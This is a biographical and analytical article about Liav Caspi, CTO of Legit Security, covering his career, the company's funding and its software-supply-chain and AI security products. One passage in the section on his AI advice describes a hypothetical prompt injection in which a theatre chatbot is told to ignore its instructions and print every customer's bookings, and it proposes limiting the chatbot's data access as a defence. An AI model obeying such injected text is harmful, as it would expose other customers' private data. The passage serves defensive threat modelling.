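# Liav Caspi: his career in software security and the founding of Legit Security

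## His work before 2020: Unit 8200, Argus and Checkmarx

Liav Caspi is an Israeli software engineer and the chief technology officer of Legit Security, which sells tools for protecting software during development. He founded it in 2020 with Roni Fuchs and Lior Barak, whom he had known since their military service. Before that, he worked in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit; at Argus, which secures the software in cars; at a very small startup; and at Checkmarx, an established maker of security tools for programmers.

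His field is application security, or AppSec, which means finding and fixing weaknesses in software that an organisation writes or assembles. Most programs today contain a good deal of code that their owners did not write.

### Three weaknesses in one small program

Suppose a theatre sells tickets through its own web application. Its two developers wrote part of the program themselves. To turn each order into a printable PDF ticket, they use an open-source package, which is code that others publish for anyone to reuse. A build pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns source code into a released program. The theatre's pipeline runs on a build server, which fetches the developers' code from where they store it, downloads the PDF package, combines the two and puts the result on the live site.

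Suppose the developers mistakenly wrote code that pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of a play's title can make the database return the customer list. A code scanner catches this kind of flaw by reading the source code without running it. It follows the visitor's text from the search box to the database command and raises a warning because nothing along the way makes the text safe. The method is called static application security testing, or SAST.

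Now suppose the search box is fine, but someone has just published a flaw in version 2.3 of the PDF package, which the theatre uses. A customer who enters a specially crafted name can run commands on the theatre's server. Version 2.4 fixes the flaw. The developers' own code contains no error, so a scanner that reads only their code won't find the flaw. A software composition analysis (SCA) tool reads the file in which the project declares its packages, works out which other packages those depend on, and looks up each name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. It reports version 2.3 and recommends 2.4. It also checks each package's licence for conditions the theatre cannot meet. It misses flaws that nobody has reported, because they are not in the database.

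Finally, an attacker might get the password to the build server and add a step to the pipeline. After the server fetches the code and before it publishes the program, the new step inserts a few lines that send every card number to the attacker. The scanner and SCA both miss this because they examine only the stored source code and the package list, which have not changed. Startupim's *Checkmarx*, an entry in a startup database, presents the company's scanner's ability to find flaws at a "pre-build stage" as an advantage, since early repairs cost less. But a scan at that stage cannot detect later tampering. To catch the intruder, the theatre would have to monitor who can log in to the build server and which steps it runs, or build the program again on a clean machine and compare the two results.

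All of this together is usually called the software supply chain. Wrobel's *Israeli-founded cybersecurity startup raises $40m to help mitigate threats to AI apps* defines it as the systems, infrastructure, processes and people involved in developing software. Enterprise Security's *Redefining the Future of Software Supply Chain Security* (2022) includes build servers and artifact repositories, the stores where teams keep finished components. Attackers target these parts, and SecurityWeek's *Legit Security Raises $30M to Tackle Supply Chain Security* attributes investors' interest in the problem to the breaches at SolarWinds, Kaseya and Codecov.

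Fuchs described a less dramatic case to theCUBE, a technology interview programme. A large financial company was constantly releasing applications through a build server that was exposed and had vulnerabilities. The company's security team had given the server low priority because the vulnerability did not look serious on its own. But an intruder there could have reached the source code and, through it, everyone who relied on the software. The case shows how a ranking based only on the flaw can go wrong, though it doesn't show how common such servers are, because Fuchs did not name the customer and he sells the product that found the problem.

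### Unit 8200 and Argus

Caspi began his career in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations. His speaker profile at SANS, a security training organisation, gives the fullest public account of his early career and lists engineering, team-lead and project-management roles in the unit. SC Media's *Liav Caspi* lists leadership roles in "product management, platform architecture, and engineering" across Unit 8200, Argus and Checkmarx, but does not specify which he held at each. Neither profile names a project he worked on in the army.

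Unit 8200 matters to the later story mainly because Caspi got to know Fuchs and Barak while serving there. Orbach (2022) describes this connection in *Legit Security raises $26.5 million Series A to protect software supply chains*, a news report for the Israeli business daily Calcalist, and Fuchs gives the same account in his launch post for Legit Security. Fuchs adds that the unit had taught them that "anything is possible" in cybersecurity with the right talent, focus and resources. His account is a founder's recollection in a marketing post, but nobody disputes that the three knew each other from the unit.

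After the army, Caspi went to Argus Cyber Security, an Israeli company that protects vehicles against hacking. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, some of which control the brakes or the steering, and they exchange messages over a network inside the vehicle. An attacker who gets into one of them, for instance through the car's internet connection, may be able to send commands to the others. According to SANS, Caspi worked on building security into automotive software. His later career dealt with web applications and software packages, which are quite different, but carmakers also assemble their products from many suppliers' code, and repairing those products after the sale is expensive.

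### Lumobit: founder or first employee?

His next employer was Lumobit, which SANS describes only as "an early-stage startup" that Checkmarx later bought. Orbach names the company and reports that Fuchs founded it after being one of the first employees of Aorato, a security startup that Microsoft bought in 2014. Caspi and Barak joined as Lumobit's first employees, and within a few months it merged into Checkmarx.

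Legit Security's own website now gives a different account. In December 2026, its *AI is changing software development. Security must lead* credited all three founders with creating a cyber startup that Checkmarx later acquired. The page does not name the startup, but it is almost certainly the same one.

Orbach's version has the better support. The SANS speaker profile also says that Caspi "joined" the startup. Such profiles normally come from the speaker, and a founder would have little reason to describe himself as an employee. ISSA's *Liav Caspi*, from a professional association for security specialists, has the same text word for word, so it isn't independent evidence. Legit Security was also more careful in an earlier version of its page, *Protecting Global Software*, which was still online in April 2026 and had a short biography of each founder. Only Fuchs's biography mentioned startup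 acquisitions, and Caspi's listed Unit 8200, Checkmarx and Argus without claiming that he had founded anything before Legit. The Org's *Lior Barak*, an unsigned directory entry and weak evidence by itself, likewise lists Lumobit among the places where Barak held engineering and development jobs.

The only evidence against this is one sentence on a marketing page that describes three people collectively, and it may not be meant as a correction. When a company has a handful of people and exists for less than a year, its first employees do much of the creating, so a copywriter summarizing three careers in one line could easily write "created" for all of them. If the page means that Caspi was a founder of Lumobit, it is probably wrong.

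The only description of Lumobit's product comes from Startupim's *Lumobit*, which lists a Tel Aviv company with at most ten staff. The product was for handling security alerts, the warnings that monitoring tools raise when something on a network looks suspicious. Large organisations get far more of these than their analysts can read. Lumobit's software was supposed to learn from how an organisation's security staff had handled past alerts, and then handle new ones automatically. Startupim says the company was founded in 2018 and sold that July. This fits the few months in Orbach's report, but the database is the only source for the month. Startupim's *Lumobit · raw details* also carries the note "Profile claimed by owner", so the company may well have written the description itself. The entry lists no founders.

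According to Orbach, the merger was meant to establish an open-source security business at Checkmarx. That work involves checking a program's packages for known flaws, which has little to do with sorting alerts from a live network. If the description of Lumobit's product is right, Checkmarx gave the team a different kind of work, and it probably wanted the people more than the product. Neither company has published the terms of the deal.

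### Checkmarx and its package checker

Checkmarx was much bigger. Emmanuel Benzaquen and Maty Siman had founded it in 2006 in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv, and it mainly sold the kind of code scanner that would have caught the theatre's faulty search box. Israel Hayom's *How one Israeli startup changed the global landscape of cybersecurity* (2020) reported that its clients included ten of the world's largest software companies, four of the largest American banks, government agencies and militaries. Some clients used the scanner on programs that others had written for them. Benzaquen gave the example of the US federal government, which has to check applications from outside suppliers. In 2020 the private-equity firm Hellman & Friedman bought Checkmarx at a valuation of $1.15 billion, which The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli cybersecurity firm Checkmarx acquired for $1.15 billion* called the largest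 acquisition ever of an application security company.

According to SANS, Caspi led both the architecture and the product management of Checkmarx's SCA product. The architect decides how the system fits together, including how it collects the list of packages from a customer's project, where the vulnerability database sits, and how the results get back to the developer. The product manager talks to customers and decides what the team should build and in what order. At a large company, different people often hold these jobs, so one person doing both suggests a small team at an early stage. Company biographies of Barak also suggest this, since they put him on the "founding team" of the same product. Legit Security repeated that detail when it announced Barak's promotion to chief operating officer.

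Checkmarx launched the product on 2 June 2020 under the name CxSCA (Checkmarx, 2020). In its announcement, the company repeated a familiar complaint that existing tools produced long, inaccurate lists of vulnerable packages and left developers unsure where to begin. CxSCA would automatically rank the findings by risk. It drew on a database that Checkmarx's researchers maintained, which included flaws not yet listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Customers could use it alone or with the code scanner, in which case they set up each project once for both scans. For the theatre, one system would then warn about both the search box and the PDF package, but nobody would be responsible for the build server yet.

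Checkmarx sold CxSCA as an online service. The vendor hosts such a product and customers use it over the internet, so they have no servers to maintain for it. This suits SCA particularly well because new vulnerabilities come out every day, and the vendor can update one central database for everybody. Online delivery also changes the architect's work, because a single system has to serve many customers at once and keep their data separate.

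SANS describes CxSCA as "the first SaaS solution by Checkmarx dealing with open source security", SaaS being software as a service. This could mean that CxSCA was Checkmarx's first online service of any kind, or only its first for open-source security. The narrower meaning is safer, because Checkmarx's own announcement called the product new but did not claim it was the company's first online service. The announcement quotes Nir Livni, then vice president of products, and does not mention Caspi. That is normal for a press release and does not count against Caspi's account, but the evidence for his leading role in CxSCA therefore comes from profiles that he or his present company probably supplied.

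Caspi later described the job more broadly. "I led the AppSec product at Checkmarx," he told CIO Influence, a trade site, in an undated interview given after he had founded Legit. SCA is a branch of application security, so this is true if "the AppSec product" means the one he worked on. The more literal reading, that he led the company's main product or its whole range, is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. By June 2020 Checkmarx was selling several application security products, including the code scanner, security training for developers, and a tool that tests programs while they run. Livni was in charge of products overall. The flagship scanner had its own product director, Ori Bendet, by May 2021, according to Black Hat's *Ori Bendet*, although that was after Caspi had left and doesn't show who ran it earlier. The SANS wording is more reliable because it is more exact.

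The dates on which Caspi joined and left Unit 8200, Argus, Lumobit and Checkmarx are not public. SANS lists the jobs in order but gives no years. If the sale took place in July 2018, as Startupim reports, he would have joined Checkmarx in the middle of that year, and the team would have had just under two years to bring CxSCA to market. By September 2020, three months after the launch, he had founded Legit Security with Fuchs and Barak because all three were convinced that scanning code was no longer enough.

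## Founding and funding Legit Security, 2020 to 2023

Fuchs became the company's chief executive, Caspi its chief technology officer, and Barak its vice president of research and development. Fuchs had the most business experience. According to an earlier Legit Security team page, he had led product and business units at Microsoft and Checkmarx, each time after the larger company bought the startup where he worked. Barak had an engineering background. According to the same page, Caspi led product management and strategy, so he apparently combined technical and product work at Legit, as he had at Checkmarx.

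Orbach, Wrobel and Jewish Business News' *Legit Security Raises $40 Million* (2023) all date the founding to September 2020, and theCUBE's date of late 2020 is compatible. SiliconANGLE's *Application security posture management platform startup Legit Security raises $40M* gives 2021, which is almost certainly a mistake, because Fuchs wrote in January 2022 that the company had already spent more than a year in stealth (building its product without publicity). The difference of a few months matters because the most famous attack on a software supply chain became public in December 2020.

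### The case against another code scanner

Fuchs explained the founders' reasoning in his launch post for Legit Security, dated 28 January 2022. He began by saying that companies had changed how they make software by moving it to the cloud, releasing small updates continuously, and automating the steps leading to each release. A program now combined the work of many contributors with packages from many places, on servers that someone had to configure correctly.

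All of this gives an attacker more ways in. Fuchs wrote that attacks on these systems were growing by two to six times a year, depending on the report. So wide a range suggests that the growth was poorly measured. In its funding announcement two weeks later, Legit Security (2022) instead cited a forecast from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner. Gartner expected 45% of organisations to have suffered an attack on their software supply chain by 2025, three times the share in 2021, which implies about 15% that year. Orbach reported the forecast as a tripling in the number of attacks, which is a different measure because one organisation can suffer many attacks.

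The three founders had spent years building tools that scan code, and Fuchs concluded that "the world doesn't need another code scanner". He wanted software that would set rules for the whole development environment and check continuously that people and machines followed them. For example, a rule might bar developers from changing the released program without a colleague's approval.

Fuchs was right about scanners, as the tampering with the theatre's build server illustrates. But the remedy may not have to be a new product, because a company could also tighten the settings on each system it already has. Fuchs answered that large companies do not know what they have, and quoted a customer as saying, "I can't protect what I don't know." This is plausible for a bank with hundreds of development teams, but much less so for a theatre with two developers and one server. Legit did aim at big enterprises,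 especially in finance and technology, according to theCUBE.

### SolarWinds came after the founding

SolarWinds is an American company that makes software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers inserted malicious code into one of its products, Orion, and used it to break into companies and US government agencies, including military and intelligence services, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Software Supply Chain Security with Michael Lieberman* (2023). Steven Adair, whose firm Volexity investigated several of the break-ins, told a16z, a venture capital firm with a podcast, that tens of thousands of customers used SolarWinds' software.

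The SolarWinds hackers added their code during the build, as the theatre's intruder had. Customers installed the malicious version as an ordinary update from a supplier they trusted. The hackers wanted to reach those customers, whereas the theatre's intruder was after one company's card numbers. A year later, according to Fortune (2021), SolarWinds was making essentially three versions of each new product, each with its own security checks and access permissions. An intruder with access to only one version could not alter all three.

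The SolarWinds attack can't have inspired the founders, although it fits their argument well. *3 Software Supply Chain Security Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them*, a webcast by Caspi and his colleague John Tierney, dates the attack to December 2020, when the company was about three months old. The attack does seem to have helped with sales. Caspi and Tierney credited it with drawing many organisations' attention to the problem, and Fuchs told Orbach that security managers he met in the early days "couldn't wait for our product", though his launch post does not mention SolarWinds.

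Orbach also lists Kaseya, Codecov and Log4j among the incidents that made companies take the subject seriously. All three became public in 2021, after Legit was founded. Log4j was a flaw in a widely used open-source package, the kind of problem SCA tools look for, so it is at least as good an argument for the product Caspi had built at Checkmarx as for his new one.

### What the first product did

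When Legit came out of stealth, SecurityWeek remarked that little was known about the product beyond the company's promises. *The Future of Software Supply Chain Security* (2022), a two-page Legit Security brochure, describes an online service that customers connected to the systems their developers used, including build pipelines and the servers behind them. Customers did not have to install Legit's software on their own machines.

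At the theatre, the service would first find and list the place where the developers keep their code, the build server and any security tools already in use, and it would keep the list up to date. It would then check what it found against several hundred rules. It might report a build step that runs unsafely, a badly configured server, or a password left where others could read it. If a developer switched off a safeguard, the security staff would get an alert. Legit also gave a security score, apparently out of ten, so that a large company could compare its teams.

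In the 2022 announcement, four customers described how they used the product. Bob Durfee of Takeda, a Japanese drug maker, used the scores to measure his teams and show that they were improving. ACV Auctions, an online car marketplace, tracked settings that had drifted from what its security staff wanted. Melio, a payments company, needed to meet its financial partners' requirements, and Netskope, itself a security company, said Legit complemented the application security tools it already had. Companies pick satisfied customers for their press releases, but it is still informative that all four praised the overview and the rules, and none mentioned an attack that Legit had stopped.

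Legit's product might have caught the SolarWinds hackers before they reached the build server, if they had got in through a weak password or an unnecessary permission. Catching them afterwards would have been much harder. A service with no software on the build machine depends on what the connected systems report about themselves, and those reports may look normal while a hidden program swaps one file for another during the build. Fuchs told Orbach that the product could identify attacks as they happened, but the brochure's examples are unsafe settings and leaked data, which are weaknesses that exist before an attack.

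### Three rounds of investment

Young technology companies usually raise money by selling shares in successive rounds, starting with a small seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. Legit raised $3.5 million in seed money from Cyberstarts, an Israeli fund run by Gili Raanan that invests in security companies. Two business databases, Preqin's *Legit Security, Ltd* and Startupim's *Legit Security*, date the investment to September 2020. If they are right, the founders had an investor the same month they set up the company. Fuchs told Orbach that they had their first paying customer within eight months, which would be by about May 2021.

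The company announced its Series A on 10 February 2022. Bessemer Venture Partners and TCV led the round, and Startupim also lists Cerca Partners as an investor. The deal was probably made a little earlier, because Fuchs said in Orbach's article that the company had raised money two months before. Legit then had 45 employees. It planned to hire more engineers and build an American sales organisation with offices in Austin and Palo Alto. Fuchs said he had no plans to raise more money.

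Nineteen months later, on 20 September 2023, Legit Security (2023) announced a Series B of $40 million. CRV, an American venture capital firm, led it, and Cyberstarts, Bessemer and TCV invested again. Besides Takeda, the named customers now included Google, the New York Stock Exchange and Kraft Heinz, and SiliconANGLE also listed Netskope and the restaurant chain Chipotle. The company published neither its revenue nor its number of customers. It said that the typical customer's use of the platform had nearly doubled within a year of starting, which is encouraging but does not show how much customers paid. By December 2023 it had 99 employees, according to Startupim, more than twice as many as at the Series A.

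The company had also changed how it described its product, from software supply chain protection in 2022 to application security posture management (ASPM) by the Series B. ASPM collects the findings of many security tools in one place, links them to the systems they affect, and ranks them. At the theatre, the faulty search box, the outdated PDF package and the exposed build server would appear in one list, with the most dangerous at the top. SC Media describes this as an extension of the founders' original idea, in which the platform now also takes in flaws found by other tools. Legit therefore began to depend partly on the code scanners that Fuchs had called insufficient.

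Legit had a commercial reason to adopt the new name. Gartner had predicted that more than 40% of organisations that build their own applications would take up ASPM by 2026. James Green, the CRV partner behind the investment, hoped that Legit would do for this market what Wiz, a successful Israeli-founded company, had done for cloud security. He had just invested in Legit, so his optimism was to be expected.

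### $70 million, $73.5 million or $77 million?

Published totals for Legit's funding differ, starting with the size of the Series A. Orbach counted $3.5 million in seed money and $26.5 million in Series A funding, for a total of $30 million. The company and Globes' *Software supply chain protection co Legit Security raises $30m* (2022) gave $30 million for the Series A alone and mentioned the seed money separately. In totals that include the Series B, Startupim used the $26.5 million figure for the Series A, and Employbl's *Legit Security Funding & Investors*, a page on a jobs site, used $30 million.

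| How the total comes about (millions of dollars) | Seed | Series A | Series B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed money inside the first $30 million | 3.5 | 26.5 | 40 | 70 |
| Seed money on top of the first $30 million | 3.5 | 30 | 40 | 73.5 |
| Press reports in 2023 | no figure | no figure | 40 | 77 |

Wrobel's report and Arghire's SecurityWeek article, *Legit Security Raises $40 Million in Series B Financing*, both give the $77 million total. SC Media gives it too, crediting the technology news site TechCrunch. None of them breaks the figure down, and the company's own release gives no total. The three reports are probably not independent, since reporters covering the same announcement often get such a figure from the company or from each other.

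The known rounds fall short of $77 million by either $7 million or $3.5 million. The smaller gap equals the seed round. Someone may have counted the seed money twice, or Cyberstarts may have put in a second, unannounced $3.5 million, which would make the seed investment $7 million. Both explanations are guesses. It is safest to say that Legit raised at least $70 million by September 2023, and possibly as much as $77 million.

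No public announcement of a fourth funding round has appeared. The only sign of one is in Raising.fi's *Legit Security*, a page on a site that tracks startup funding, which lists a round on 30 June 2025 without an amount or an investor. The page also gives September 2023 as the company's first round, so it missed both the seed money and the Series A. A May 2026 copy of Startupim's *Legit Security* shows only three rounds, but it also still shows 99 employees, so perhaps nobody had updated it since 2023. In December 2026, Legit Security's own website named the same four investors as at the Series B, which makes a large round with a new lead investor unlikely. A small round is still possible, because the website also leaves out Cerca Partners.

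### How AI entered the founding story

In his launch post, Fuchs traced the company's origin to the shift to cloud computing, frequent releases and automated pipelines, without mentioning AI. The funding announcement of February 2022 does not mention AI either. Caspi's account to CIO Influence begins similarly, with large Checkmarx customers whose security tools could not keep up with modern software development.

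Legit Security raised its $40 million Series B partly to address new risks from AI. Developers were using AI coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and building language models into their products. Wrobel noted that Apple and Samsung were reportedly restricting their employees' use of such tools for fear of leaking private information. Fuchs still described the company's founding purpose as securing the world's software, and presented the work on AI as something the new money would add.

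Legit Security now presents AI as part of its founders' thinking from the start. In December 2026, its company page stated that the founders had "a clear view" of "how AI was changing software development for good" before they started. Fuchs had made a similar but slightly weaker claim that June, when he said in a company release that Legit Security "was built for this moment" and that AI-generated code was always going to outpace the older security methods.

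The 2022 account is more credible because it is much closer to the events. The founders could have talked about AI in 2020, since simple tools that completed a programmer's lines already existed. But GitHub did not release even a preview of Copilot until June 2021, nine months after the founding. When Fuchs wrote his launch post half a year after that, he had good reason to mention such foresight and did not.

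The new story also fits poorly with Fuchs's earlier argument that the dangerous part of modern software was everything around the code. An AI assistant that writes large amounts of faulty code makes the code itself a pressing problem again, and by June 2026 Legit was selling a platform with its own code scanner.

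## His work as chief technology officer and public speaker

According to SC Media, Caspi's work as chief technology officer covers strategy, research and product management. The older Legit Security team page lists similar duties for him, but also lists Barak as leading "the product, engineering and operations teams" and Yoav Stahl as leading the product organisation. Perhaps Caspi decided where the product should go while the other two ran the teams that built it, but neither profile explains how the three divided the product work.

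The leadership team around Caspi has changed since 2025. Stahl became vice president of product in April of that year, when Barak was chief product and engineering officer, according to Legit Security (2025). Barak was promoted to chief operating officer in August. In April 2026 the company named Omri Arnon head of engineering. Arnon had spent more than five years building engineering teams at SentinelOne, another security company.

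In October 2026 Eitan Worcel became chief strategy officer, a title that seems to overlap with Caspi's responsibility for strategy. Worcel was a founder of Mobb, which specialises in repairing security flaws automatically. Prosner (2026), in the Hebrew-language news report *Eitan Worcel appointed chief strategy officer at Legit Security*, writes that Worcel's task is to speed up Legit Security's growth and that he reports to Fuchs. That task sounds more commercial than technical. Neither this report nor the announcement of Arnon's appointment mentions any change in Caspi's duties, and in December 2026 Legit Security gave only his title.

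Legit Security lists eleven blog posts under Caspi's name from June 2022 to February 2026, and a newer copy of the list adds one from August 2026. Several simply announce features. Marketing staff often help with posts like these, so the posts are better evidence of the positions Caspi has put his name to than of how he writes.

### Open source and the "software factory"

In a June 2022 Legit Security post, *The Open Source Community And Its Critical Role in Software Supply Chain*, Caspi argued that attacks on the software supply chain threaten everyone, so companies have to work on the problem together.

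Legit's research team had looked for weaknesses in build pipelines that run on GitHub Actions, a service many projects use, and found unsafe patterns in popular open-source projects. The team warned the owners, and many, including Apache and Nginx, fixed the problems right away. Caspi credited the discoveries to the company rather than himself.

He also wrote that Legit was building its product around public security frameworks, including SLSA, which Google published in 2021. SLSA uses provenance, a record of the source code and build process that produced a program. If the theatre checked this record before each release, it could notice that a program had not come from the expected build. This would help against the kind of tampering that code scanners miss, as long as the intruder could not also forge the record.

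Caspi stated the founders' original argument most directly two years later, in Legit Security's *Don’t Protect Your Software Supply Chain, Defend the Entire Software Factory*. He used "software factory" to mean all the tools and systems that code passes through before it becomes a finished product. He preferred this term because he believed many security specialists took "supply chain" to mean only other people's code.

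His evidence was a Legit survey of members of ISSA, the professional association. Of the respondents, 71% focused mainly on third-party or open-source packages, and 29% used a definition that covered the whole process. Caspi called the majority's view "dangerously narrow and antiquated". The description of his webcast with Tierney went a little further, attributing "misconceptions" to the 71%.

The survey doesn't really support this. In ordinary English a supply chain consists of suppliers, so the majority used the term normally. A security manager who defines it narrowly may still guard the build servers carefully and call that work something else. To show that the narrow definition causes harm, Legit would have had to compare how well the two groups protected their build systems, and Caspi reported no such comparison.

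He was more convincing on how the factory goes wrong in practice. Modern programs need hundreds of secrets, the passwords and digital keys that systems use to prove their identity to each other. A developer may paste a key into the code for a test and forget to remove it. If this were the key to the theatre's card-payment service, anyone who could read the code could use the key. Caspi pointed to the April 2024 breach of Sisense, a data-analysis company, in which attackers broke into a server that held code and used the secrets they stole to get further into the organisation.

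His remedy begins with the security staff and developers listing every system involved in making the software. They then decide which risks to deal with first. Caspi acknowledged that a company could do this by hand but recommended automated tools, which Legit sells.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

In August 2024 Caspi announced that Legit had joined the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Google had launched this industry group three weeks earlier, on 18 July, with a post by two of its security executives, Adkins and Venables (2024), titled *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. The group operates under OASIS, a nonprofit that oversees open-source projects. Its founding members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024).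 Caspi said Legit was the first ASPM vendor to join.

In his post for Legit Security, he argued that companies were adopting AI much faster than they were securing it. He cited an IBM survey in which only 24% of new AI projects had a security component. He also warned that developers were downloading malicious models from public collections such as Hugging Face and building them into their own programs. Like an open-source package, a downloaded model was made by a stranger, and the developer usually can't tell by looking whether it is safe.

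Caspi singled out three of CoSAI's projects. One would extend SLSA's provenance records to AI models, so that a company could check where a model came from, much as it might check a program. Another would help security staff choose defences against AI-related attacks. A third would produce a list of risks, a checklist and a scorecard for organisations to assess their own AI products. The provenance project fits Legit's earlier work best, because Caspi had been recommending SLSA for ordinary software since 2022.

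He did not say what Legit would contribute. The announcement also had a commercial use, since the company introduced its AI Security Command Center the same day. This part of its platform shows security teams where developers are using AI.

In July 2025 CoSAI published a white paper on risks in the AI supply chain. Roth (2025) presented it in *AI Systems Are Only as Secure as Their Supply Chains* on behalf of Thomson Reuters, a new member. She named Google, Microsoft, IBM and PayPal among the contributors but did not mention Legit, though she may have picked only the best-known names. In May 2026 CoSAI joined the US standards agency NIST and several other bodies in an effort to make AI security guidance more consistent, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026).

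### His advice on using AI in software

Caspi gave his fullest practical advice in the CIO Influence interview, which is undated but probably appeared between mid-August and mid-November 2025. In it he discusses the Legit MCP Server, which the company launched on 30 June 2025. CIO Influence's item on Barak's promotion, *Legit Security Announces Leadership Promotions in Operations, Customer Success and Sales*, has a lower page number, which suggests that the interview came after that news of 12 August. Caspi does not mention VibeGuard, a product for AI-written code that Legit launched on 12 November. The interview also ends with the company description that Legit used in its press releases that summer and had replaced by November.

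He recommended treating an AI component "like any other software dependency", but with closer scrutiny. A dependency is anything from outside a program that the program needs to work. Under this approach, a company would find out where it uses AI, judge whether each model and its provider deserve trust, and set rules for use before something goes wrong.

Suppose the theatre adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bookings. Treating the chatbot's model as a dependency means recording its name, version and supplier, where it runs, and what it can read. If the supplier later announces a problem, the developers will know at once whether it affects them.

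AI models are only partly comparable to packages. Version 2.3 of the PDF package has the same flaw for everyone, and version 2.4 removes it. A model can answer one question safely and almost the same question unsafely, so no database can list all its faults by version. Caspi recognises this difference when he calls for closer scrutiny and recommends modelling threats specific to AI.

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what damage they could do. The theatre's developers might ask what would happen if a customer told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and print everyone's bookings. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows text as a command when it should treat it as information. The developers cannot be sure that the model will refuse, but they can give it access only to the logged-in customer's bookings, so that it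 has no others to reveal. Caspi would also have them ask how the supplier trained the model and where it runs.

Two developers could write down the inventory, the rules and the likely attacks in an afternoon without a product from Legit, and the exercise would be useful even if they never bought another security tool. That is the best reason to take Caspi's advice seriously despite his commercial interest. The advice also agrees with the work of CoSAI, whose member companies include both suppliers and buyers of AI models.

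### From a listed flaw to a proposed fix

The Legit MCP Server is used after a tool has found a flaw. It is built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Before MCP, engineers had to write a custom connection for each data source they wanted a model to use, as Amey Desai of the data company Nexla explained in SE Radio's *Amey Desai on the Model Context Protocol*. Now Legit can write one server that works with any AI coding assistant that supports MCP.

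On one side of the server are assistants such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Claude Code. On the other are the findings that Legit has already collected from a customer's security tools. Legit Security's *Meet Legit MCP* describes how a developer uses the connection. At the theatre, it would go roughly like this:

1. The code scanner finds the unsafe search box, and Legit records the flaw along with its location and priority.
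2. A developer opens the project and asks the assistant, in plain English, to show the critical vulnerabilities and help fix them.
3. The assistant requests the relevant findings from the Legit server, which returns the search-box flaw and the information Legit has about it.
4. The assistant reads the surrounding code and proposes a change that keeps the visitor's text separate from the database command.
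5. The developer reviews the change, tests it and decides whether to accept it.

Without the server, someone on the security team would usually read the finding on a separate screen, write a ticket and wait for a developer to have time for it. Caspi told CIO Influence that developers could now generate a fix "within minutes". This is believable for a simple flaw, because much of the old process was waiting. The developer still has to check that the search box works and that the flaw is gone.

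Security staff can query the same data, for example to find which teams introduced the most critical flaws last quarter, without building a report. In Legit Security's launch announcement (2025), Caspi called this "a game changer". He also said that the server made secure coding "100 times easier, faster and just more enjoyable", but gave no basis for the figure. SiliconANGLE's *Legit Security launches MCP Server to secure AI-generated code* (2025) repeated the quotation without testing it.

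In its announcement, the company also said that the server guaranteed automatic investigation and repair of AI-generated code. The procedure above cannot guarantee this, because it starts only when a developer asks a question, and a developer in a hurry may not ask.

Legit has since automated more of the work. In July 2025 it added a choice between basic, semi-automated and fully automated repair, according to Legit Security (2025). In 2026 it launched agents, which are AI programs that carry out several steps on their own. They choose a flaw, write a fix and submit it to the developers as a proposed change. Legit extended this to open-source packages that September (Legit Security, 2026). For the theatre, such an agent could propose updating the PDF package from version 2.3 to 2.4. This applies AI to the problem Caspi had worked on at Checkmarx.

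### Does AI-written code have subtle but critical flaws?

Caspi told CIO Influence that daily use of AI assistants "opens the door to subtle yet critical issues in quality, legal, and security". A security flaw of this kind could arise if the theatre's developers asked an assistant for a page that shows a customer's order. The assistant might write a page that looks up whatever order number appears in the web address without checking who owns the order. The page would work in every test with the developers' own orders, but a customer who changed one digit would see a stranger's name and seat. A code scanner may miss the flaw because every line is valid and the database command is safe.

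Caspi gave no figure for how often assistants make such mistakes. In a press release of 29 April 2025, Legit Security (2025) quoted him as saying that security "has taken a backseat" and that AI-generated code was "often" open to attack. Three months later he predicted, more cautiously, that security "may take a backseat". Legit Security's unsigned post *The Risks of AI-Generated Software Development* goes further than he did and rates AI-written code below human work. It attributes this to the uneven quality of the code that companies use to train their models, but offers no measurement.

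Researchers without a security product to sell have also taken the risk seriously. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts insecure code first among three categories of risk. The other two are attacks on the models themselves and harmful downstream effects, such as faulty code ending up in the training data of later models. The report supports Caspi's claim that the danger exists, but it does not establish how common the flaws are in late 2026, because coding models have improved a great deal since it came out.

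A fair test would give the same tasks to current assistants and experienced programmers, then check separately whether each program works and whether an attacker can abuse it. The security check matters because a program can work and still have a subtle flaw. Until someone checks Caspi's "often" against such results, it is a vendor's impression, though he may have formed it by talking to many customers.

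His advice holds even if AI writes safer code than people do, because companies need more checking if AI increases the amount of code faster than it reduces the rate of flaws. Suppose the theatre's developers used to write 1,000 lines a week with two security flaws, and with an assistant they write 4,000 lines with one flaw per thousand. The rate of flaws has halved, but the same two people now have to find four new flaws a week instead of two. This growth in code is a better argument for automated security tools than the claim that assistants write code carelessly.

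### Selling the remedy, and using it

Legit sells such tools, and VibeGuard is the one closest to Caspi's advice. It is named after "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and let AI write it. According to Legit Security (2025), VibeGuard gives coding agents security instructions, checks code as they write it, and blocks risky behaviour such as exposing sensitive files. It also blocks malicious MCP servers, because MCP, the standard that lets an assistant fetch Legit's findings, can also connect it to an attacker. By then, Legit's research team had reported serious flaws in coding assistants themselves, so the company has some expertise in the subject as well as a commercial interest.

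The first version of VibeGuard worked inside code editors. For version 2.0, Legit Security (2026) moved it onto the developer's computer itself. The company criticised tools that run as code editor extensions because they are hard to install across a company and easy for a user to remove. This criticism seems to apply to the first VibeGuard as well. Caspi said the aim was "enhancing agents rather than blocking" them, although the new version can still block dangerous commands, such as one that would destroy a customer's live data.

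Caspi's January 2026 post for Legit Security, *When Security Incidents Break*, describes the company using VibeGuard on its own work in response to two security emergencies: React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, and Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread through open-source packages. Security managers immediately wanted to know whether they were affected, but Caspi wrote that finding out could take hours or days because staff had to search their package lists by hand.

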